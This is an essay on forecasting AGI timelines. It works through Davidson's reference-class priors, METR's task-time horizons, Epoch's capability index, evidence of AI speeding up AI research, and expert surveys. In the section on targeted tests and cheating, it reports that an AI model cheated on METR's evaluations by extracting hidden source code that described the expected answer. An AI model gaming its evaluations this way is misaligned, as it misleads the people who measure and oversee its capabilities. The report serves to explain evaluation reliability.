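- **Number of virtual successes (v):** how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. The general formula is 1/(1/q + n/v). If q is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the yearly chance to 1/1,100 when v is 0.1, to 1/200 when v is 1, and only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson favours values from 0.5 to 1.
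- **Regime start-time:** the date from which failures count, usually 1956.
- **Trial definition:** what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a certain amount of growth in research.

The estimate depends most on the first-trial probability. Assuming yearly trials from 1956, one virtual success and no AGI by 2020, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/50, 4.2% if it is 1/300 and 0.5% if it is 1/3,000.

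The start-time matters less. If q is 1/300, starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate work since then. With that start, Davidson gets about 3% by weighting each year by the technological progress made in it. Counting every year as a full trial gives 0.2%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research.

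### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose q. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting probability.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Weight Davidson gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 (conservative) and 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
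| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other major technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For transformative technologies, he counts only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He assumes that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress, so his yearly chance for modern times is higher than two events in 10,000 years would imply. AGI is only one of the technologies that might transform society, so its yearly chance should be lower than the chance for transformative technologies as a whole.

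The other technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on high values of q. If a high q were justified for every ambitious goal, we would expect researchers to complete several world-changing projects each decade, but they don't. The estimate from mathematics uses data from the research group AI Impacts on how long conjectures took to resolve. Davidson considers these the best data of the four, but doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

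He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and says that another forecaster could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. He chooses 1/300 by judgement after considering the four classes, rather than by combining them with a formula.

### Adjusting for the growth of research

Davidson also defines trials by growth in research, because a year in which thousands of people work on AI is a more serious attempt than a year in which dozens do. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he takes 4% a year as typical growth for a research field and counts each 4% of growth as one trial. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so he counts nearly three trials a year. He uses percentages because each extra researcher tends to add less as a field grows.

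A third definition of a trial uses computing power. On one image recognition test, better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total research effort roughly doubled. Because 44 is about five and a half doublings, Davidson treats a 1% increase in research as equivalent to a 5% increase in computation, so a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system counts as one trial. He also tries estimates based on the computation a human brain performs in 30 years and the computation all nervous systems performed during evolution.

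Faster growth adds failures to the past as well as attempts to the future, but overall it raises the forecast.

| Forecast | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036, calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| By 2036, growth in researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| By 2036, growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| By 2036, all combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| By 2100, all combined | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives a combined forecast of about 11% by 2050, which doesn't reach 50% until after 2100. It also mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. That probability is 1/300, or 0.33%, and 4% is his calendar-year forecast for 2036.

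These forecasts assume that nobody had built AGI by 2020. Davidson calculates that if there is still none by 2025, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from losing five of the sixteen years in which AGI could have arrived.

Some of his growth assumptions are already out of date. In his conservative case, the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. An updated calculation would include more trials, although many would already have failed.

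### A list of successes

In a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson defends the reference class he trusts most. He calls a technology "feasible" if a large proportion of experts say it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion say it may be possible within decades.

This definition differs from practical feasibility, since experts can be wrong about what people can build. It also includes a forecast of timing. Davidson says his method sets aside AI researchers' beliefs about when AGI will arrive, but he uses those beliefs to decide that AGI belongs in the class. The surveys he cites as evidence of those beliefs date from 2017 and 2020, long after the 1956 starting point to which q applies.

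The supplement lists ten achievements. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but engineers had built an atomic bomb by 1945 and a nuclear power plant by 1951. In 1900, treatments for infection relied mostly on folklore, but by 1962 most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market. Sustained heavier-than-air flight was not yet possible in 1900, but astronauts had walked on the Moon by 1969. The achievements took 78 years on average, though the times varied widely.

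Davidson argues from this record that it would be overconfident to give AGI less than a 3% chance within a century of sustained work, or less than 1% within 30 years. These minimums put q above 1/3,000. He thinks q should probably be above 1/1,000, the value that gives a 9% chance within a century and 5% within 50 years. He bases these minimums on his judgement of what would be unreasonable, not on a success rate calculated from data.

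He admits that he chose the examples because they had succeeded. A simple reading of the 78-year average would put q between 1/100 and 1/50, and he divides by three to allow for the failures he left out. He thinks the bias is limited because researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so decades of sustained work on AGI suggest that it is promising. His conservative estimate of 1/300 also reflects the possibilities that AGI is unusually ambitious, that it will require thousands of separate systems, and that fields reach goals set in advance less often than they make unplanned discoveries.

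The supplement doesn't count the missing failures, but the formula shows how many would be consistent with each estimate. Eight of the ten achievements took less than a century. If q were 1/300, about 25% of goals would succeed in that time, so we would expect eight successes from 32 goals, with 24 failures. If q were 1/1,000, we would expect eight successes from about 88 goals, with 80 failures. If q were 1/50, there would be only four failures. The floor is therefore consistent with many omitted failures, but the optimistic estimate is consistent with only a few.

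Davidson also chose the start and end of each achievement in hindsight. One of his examples runs from 1895 to the completion of the standard model of particle physics, which nobody in 1895 was trying to achieve. Another runs from the first commercial steam engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. It measures how long a working technology took to spread, whereas a forecast of AGI concerns how long it will take to build one.

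### Fusion power and molecular manufacturing

Nuclear fusion has a more convincing existence proof than AGI does. It powers the Sun, and people released its energy in the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952. Governments began funding work on controlled fusion in the early 1950s. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that he expected a method to be found within two decades. Fusion power was a feasible goal of a serious field by Davidson's definition.

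More than 70 years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California had a scientific success when it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target that had received 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. As with AGI, whether researchers have reached the goal depends on how one defines it.

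Fusion shows that experts can be right that something is feasible and still be wrong about its timing by half a century. That delay doesn't refute Davidson's numbers, because it is unsurprising whether q is 1/300 or 1/50. The chance that a goal remains unmet after 75 years is 80% in the first case and 40% in the second. Only a large collection of such delays would show that his estimate is too high.

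Molecular manufacturing is harder to classify. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people might one day arrange atoms one by one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which describes tiny "assemblers" that could build almost anything from molecules. Living cells are a limited existence proof, because their ribosomes assemble proteins from smaller molecules. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that one could not work because its manipulators would be too bulky and would stick to the atoms they moved.

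A defender of Davidson's method could leave molecular manufacturing off the list of failures because experts disagreed about its feasibility and there may have been few serious attempts, since most nanotechnology funding went to other work, such as new materials. Both reasons are fair, but such reasons are easier to find once a project has disappointed people. If forecasters decide which goals were "feasible" and which fields were "serious" after seeing the results, they will again select successes without noticing.

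A better test would use goals that people wrote down in advance. Davidson proposes listing what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, then checking how well his method would have predicted the results. His report does not include such a test.

### Are yearly trials meaningless?

Each year's research builds on the last, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because researchers had to solve many other problems first. A constant chance of success per year, as in a series of coin tosses, therefore doesn't seem to describe anything real. Davidson discusses this objection at length in his reply to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

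One of his answers is that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the total time required. With q at 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than N years of research is 299/(299 + N), which is 50% for 299 years, 33% for about 600 and 20% for about 1,200. A forecaster can accept or reject these figures without imagining a series of trials. She can also avoid Laplace's problem with the length of a trial by choosing q to fit a fixed judgement, such as a 25% chance of AGI within a century. Switching from yearly to monthly trials then requires a much smaller q but gives practically the same forecast.

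Davidson also tries a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He keeps the chance of success within a century at 25%, so only the timing changes. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because requiring more achievements shifts probability from the early years to later ones.

This result depends on the forecaster not knowing how many achievements are still missing. A forecaster who knew that three independent problems remained unsolved after 64 years, and used Laplace's rule to give each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, would put the chance of solving all three at 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson's answers show that yearly trials are a harmless simplification for a forecaster who lacks this knowledge, but they do not show that 1/300 is the right number to put into the formula.

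### Is there any valid reference class?

AGI belongs to many classes at once, including goals of a scientific field, hard problems in computer science and, arguably, ancient human ambitions. Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing it with immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold, which would give a far lower q than a list that includes antibiotics and flight.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in a 2024 essay on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such records, so they turn to comparisons such as the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can learn nothing from these comparisons about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control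 of it. They conclude that the resulting probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against forecasts of extinction than against forecasts of AGI, because humans have never gone extinct but have finished many research projects and abandoned many others. They accept that the similarity between past and future cases is a matter of degree. Past research is good evidence that researchers rarely reach ambitious goals within a year or two but often reach them within a century. Laplace's rule goes wrong because it leaves out such evidence.

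Davidson responds to doubts about his choice of reference classes by using four, some suggesting high probabilities and others low ones. He describes his arguments from them as fairly weak, but thinks that together they may narrow the range. Combining them helps only if each class is somewhat relevant, because averaging irrelevant figures doesn't make them relevant. Even then, the classes give a forecaster reason to doubt a starting probability of 0.01% or 90% for the next decade or so, but not to prefer 8% to 3%.

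### Progress that a count of failures leaves out

A count of failures records only that nobody has built AGI, so 2026 counts as the same kind of failure as 1970, even though GPT-6 Astra has now solved mathematics problems that researchers expected to resist AI for years. The formula also leaves out what people know about the state of each field, which is better information than the number of failures. With q at 1/300, it gives a ten-year forecast of about 2.6% both for AGI after 70 failures and for fusion power after 75.

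Davidson deliberately left out the achievements of AI so that forecasters could start from his figures and then adjust them. When he wrote, he thought forecasters should lower the figures for the next few years, because AI systems were not close to matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and he did not expect them to catch up in that time. The evidence has since changed, at least for mathematics.

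Suppose a forecaster thinks the abilities AI has in 2026 are ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Bayes's rule then raises a starting probability of 2.6% to 21%, and Davidson's 4.6% to 33%. If she thinks those abilities are equally likely either way, because systems can master tests and still lack something essential, her starting probability doesn't change. After seven decades of research, how she judges this evidence can matter more than the exact number of failures.

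Davidson says his method is less useful when people can measure their progress and its speed. For example, an engineer forecasting when a chip would hold a certain number of transistors would extend the steady trend known as Moore's law rather than count the years in which chips had fallen short. To do the same for AGI, a forecaster needs a measure of progress whose upper end corresponds to AGI.

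## Estimating from measured trends in AI

To get a date for AGI from a trend, a forecaster needs a series of measurements, a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a value on the scale that would count as AGI. An engineer using Moore's law has all three, but an AGI forecaster has only the measurements. She has to judge whether the trend will continue and what score would count as AGI, because no test of today's systems can show either.

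### From a trend to a probability

Extending a trend line gives only one date, but a forecast needs a probability for each date. Those probabilities depend on how far such trends usually deviate from their past course. Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured this in *How predictable is technological progress?* using cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

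yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock nₜ. The shocks accumulate because each year's cost starts from the previous year's. Fitting a straight line to the same data instead assumes that the cost returns to the line after an unusual year, which makes distant forecasts look too certain.

Let K be the standard deviation of the shocks, and let m be the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The typical error τ years ahead is then about

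K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term under the root comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The drift term is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

For transistors, the drift over 37 yearly changes was −0.50, a fall in cost of about 39% a year, and K was 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 0.86, or a factor of about 2.4. So a forecaster who predicted a 150-fold fall in cost over that period should not have been surprised by a 60-fold or 350-fold fall.

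To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each past year using only the data available by then. They estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with time roughly in line with the theory, after an adjustment for the tendency of one good year to follow another. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

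Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. In this respect their test was easier than real forecasting, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies had the most erratic records, and METR's measure of AI, described below, has grown faster than anything in their data.

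### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most widely used series. It measures the length of task that an AI system can complete, in terms of how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
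2. An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, because agents succeed more often on short tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks that vary in how reliably the agent completes them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

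In a 2025 paper, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it published new estimates based on more tasks, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR 2026). METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March, so the 89-day figure is a little less certain than it looks. Forecasters who use the series often assume a doubling time of about four months.

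METR says an exponential curve fits the record up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. But the early part of a logistic curve also looks exponential, so data collected before a slowdown cannot show when it will come.

### Time to a threshold

If the doubling time stays constant, the time needed to reach a target is

doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon).

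When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A possible target of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is 125 times that limit, or about seven doublings away. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, and starting from there adds two doublings.

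| Starting point and target | Doublings | Months at 89 days each | Months at 4 months each | Months at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to 160 hours (a month's work) | 3.3 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 16 hours to 2,000 hours (a year) | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| 4 hours at 80% success to 2,000 hours | 9.0 | 26 | 36 | 63 |
| 4 hours at 80% success to 6,000 hours (three years) | 10.6 | 31 | 42 | 74 |

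If the trend continues from spring 2026, an AI system would reach a one-year horizon at 50% success between the end of 2027 and mid-2030. The dates in that range differ only because the doubling time is measured over different periods of the same series.

The choice of target also affects the forecast date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) revised their forecast for the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had required an automated coder to have an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by over six months.

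He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In the simple formula, starting from 4 hours, the two changes together cut the wait from 58 months to 36. His published median, which draws on a fuller model and other evidence, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He based the shorter doubling time on new data, but changed the target because of his impression of one model.

The choice of success rate matters more for work whose results are hard to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. A 50% success rate may be enough for a company that can run ten attempts and keep the one that passes its tests, but a company that cannot tell a good result from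 a bad one needs higher reliability.

Farmer and Lafond's method turns one of these dates into a probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster has ten quarters of data in which the horizon doubled about every four months, or 0.75 doublings a quarter, with random shocks of half a doubling. She would give a 2,000-hour horizon about a 13% chance by month 20, 50% by month 28 and 85% by month 40. If the shocks are twice as large, which seems closer to the record of fast-improving technologies, the chances become 28%, 50% and 70%. These are probabilities of reaching 2,000 hours on METR's scale, so she needs a separate estimate of how likely such a system is to be AGI.

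### Epoch's capability index

Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so that new, harder tests can extend the scale as models master old ones.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, put the best score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Growth of 15 points a year therefore corresponds to about three doublings a year, or one every four months, so the two measures agree.

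No score on the index marks AGI, but a forecaster can translate scores into something with a clearer meaning, such as revenue. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and asks how much a company would earn if it had just automated coding. The answer is also a guess, and revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as on AI ability.

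### Feedback from AI research

Everything so far assumes a steady rate of growth. If AI systems help build better AI systems, growth could speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements run out, seven doublings take 38 months.

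The AI Futures model estimates this speed-up. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding and research, and the extra labour improves the software faster, which raises effective compute further. The August version assumes that developers must train a new model before they benefit from better software, which makes very sudden accelerations less likely.

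In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in using METR's horizon to predict when an automated coder will arrive. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland and his colleagues now prefer to use coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In a simple version of this method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

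An uplift target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the current uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true uplift were 1.04, the same calculation would give 44 months.

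Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date. This is weaker support than three independent estimates, because all three methods feed into the same model and share its assumptions about effective compute. Research on other technologies shows that methods can agree and still be wrong. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend a cost trend over time with forecasts based on how much of a product people have made. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

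### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published direct evidence on feedback in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main result in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

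The estimate depends on the assumed difficulty of the tests. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, but other assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If one of Anthropic's points equals one of Epoch's, a gain of 29 points a year would double the time horizon about every two months.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more at the start. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

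Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier. They calculated that if METR was right, AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. As recently as August, they had judged events to be moving only 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
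| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all authors) |

A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone falls short of AGI, which the group equates with top-expert-dominating AI. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster who expects one should give a lower probability for 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

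A forecaster who accepts METR's findings has to avoid counting them twice. A doubling time measured during 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave researchers that year, so she should add only the effect of further increases in that help. The AI Futures Project had to correct a similar mistake in its model, which had treated the current pace as the work of human researchers alone.

### Whether computing power can keep growing

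Besides feedback, one reason to expect the trend to continue is that companies keep training models with more computing power. In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs, then growing about fourfold a year, could keep growing at that rate until 2030. Its researchers considered constraints from electric power, chip production, training data and delays in moving data between chips. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the tightest constraints.

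That finding concerns the practical feasibility of the trend, not of AGI. It also left open whether companies would pay for such a run, which might require hundreds of billions of dollars. Events since then have mostly supported the finding. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much computation as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, which matches fourfold growth per year. Revenue growth has helped to answer whether companies would pay. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had kept growing tenfold a year into the tens of billions of dollars, although by August they expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

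The evidence from 2026 gives less support for measuring progress by training compute. If METR is right, Anthropic's models began improving almost twice as fast even though their training compute did not grow any faster. The AI Futures Project now doubts that a single figure for training compute can determine what a system can do. A forecaster who uses compute also needs a threshold in operations, such as one of the brain-based estimates in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, and Epoch's study does not supply one.

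### Too few long tasks

METR's original measurements mostly used tasks that took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A one-year project is about 250 times as long as an 8-hour task. Testing AI on projects of that length is expensive, since METR would have to pay several professionals for a year each to find out how long the work takes. In September, METR (2026) used only five tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

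METR has since extended the range. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, and that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Relying on estimates makes the top of the scale less reliable than the bottom, where METR timed people doing the work.

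Kokotajlo also replies, as a colleague summarises in a comment for the AI Futures Project, that an automated coder may not need to handle very long tasks at first if it improves quickly enough to keep its horizon ahead of the tasks it has to do. The colleague adds that he doesn't feel he fully understands the argument. The argument assumes the rapid feedback that a sceptic about long tasks would doubt.

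### Targeted tests and cheating

Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train their models on similar problems, so scores may rise faster than general ability. Models can also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts.

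METR keeps some tasks private, searches the results for cheating and has several people review suspicious runs. These checks protect against known tricks, but they add human judgement to a measurement that was attractive mainly because a program could score it. Training aimed at the measured tasks is less of a problem if it also produces the general ability, as when a student learns mathematics by practising past papers.

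### Whether software can stand for all work

METR's tasks come mainly from software, which is only part of what AGI has to do. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold gap equals 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. A field in which AI trails by a factor of 1,000 would be more than three years behind, even if AI improved just as fast there.

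Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, and a program can check whether the work succeeded. Developers can use the same automatic checks to train models by trial and error, which helps to explain why models improved so quickly at coding and mathematics. Newsroom America describes two tests in the November update that depend more on judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and when models rated philosophical arguments, they did worse than people.

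Defenders of software-based forecasts reply that only AI research has to be automated first, because automated researchers could then work on other fields. This makes the forecast depend on whether AI can choose good research directions, which is hard to check automatically. Some early evidence suggests that it can. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste", though again on tasks with checkable answers.

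### Success on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at the work their researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

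Naam argues that these data show that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from Epoch's index to METR's scale give task lengths 33 and 41 times as great. He also finds that OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

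A rough calculation from OpenAI's four percentages suggests that he is right about the 80% success rate but not the 50% rate. A logistic curve through the March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures does so at a little over two hours. The 50% point therefore doubled about every five months, which is fairly close to the trend on METR's tasks. The 80% point rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, especially to estimate a success rate well outside the range OpenAI reported, but the pattern is consistent with agents that can do increasingly difficult work without becoming much more dependable.

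Part of the gap in length comes from the people used for comparison. METR's professionals are new to each project, while OpenAI's estimates concern its own research. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Sixteen hours of a newcomer's time could then be 1.6 hours of an expert's, close to the two hours at OpenAI. But a forecaster who measures the current horizon in an expert's hours must state the target in an expert's hours too. If an expert's year is the right target, starting from two hours instead of 16 adds three doublings, or another year at four months each.

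Unreliability is harder to dismiss, because a longer project gives an agent more chances to make an unnoticed mistake. If AGI requires an 80% success rate, and the length of tasks that agents can complete at that rate is hardly growing, the formula gives a date many years away. That date could also be too late, since one new method for making agents check their own work could raise reliability quickly after a long period of slow growth.

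## Estimating from surveys of experts

A forecaster can ask many AI researchers when they expect machines to reach a stated level of ability. The research group AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues.

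### What respondents estimate

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the stricter sense of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

Both instructions leave out things that could keep AGI from arriving. Under the first, HLMI counts as soon as somebody could build it, even if nobody does. The second excludes wars, economic collapse and anything else that might halt science. The answers should therefore be higher than F(t), the probability that AGI arrives by date t. Suppose a forecaster accepts the survey's 50% for some year, but sees a 10% chance that a disaster will delay HLMI beyond that year and a 5% chance that, if people can build it by then, they will decline to.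 Her own probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 43%.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's pairs and then averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so even a respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever be feasible is assigned a probability near 100% in the long run. In effect, the method sets f, the probability that AGI is practically feasible, to 1. This matters little over the next few decades, where the respondent's answers determine the shape of the curve, but it makes the later part of the curve unreliable.

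### The 50% date since 2016

AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The latest figures in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

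| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally put the wait from 2022 at 36.6 years, which gives 2059. Portfolio still uses that date.

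Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved. It then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A change in the sample doesn't seem to explain this. AI Impacts drew respondents from two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023, but the 2023 respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

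The reason respondents moved their HLMI date earlier is less clear. They also gave dates for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also used in 2016, 15 had later dates than they did then, although the HLMI date was earlier. If researchers had moved the HLMI date because each step towards it looked closer, the task dates should have moved more. They may instead have changed their minds about how much would remain to be done after those tasks, or the success of ChatGPT may have made AI progress in general seem nearer.

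The 2042 estimate is also older than its publication date suggests. Respondents gave it at the end of 2024, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5 and before nearly all the 2026 evidence on time horizons and research speed.

### Every task or every occupation

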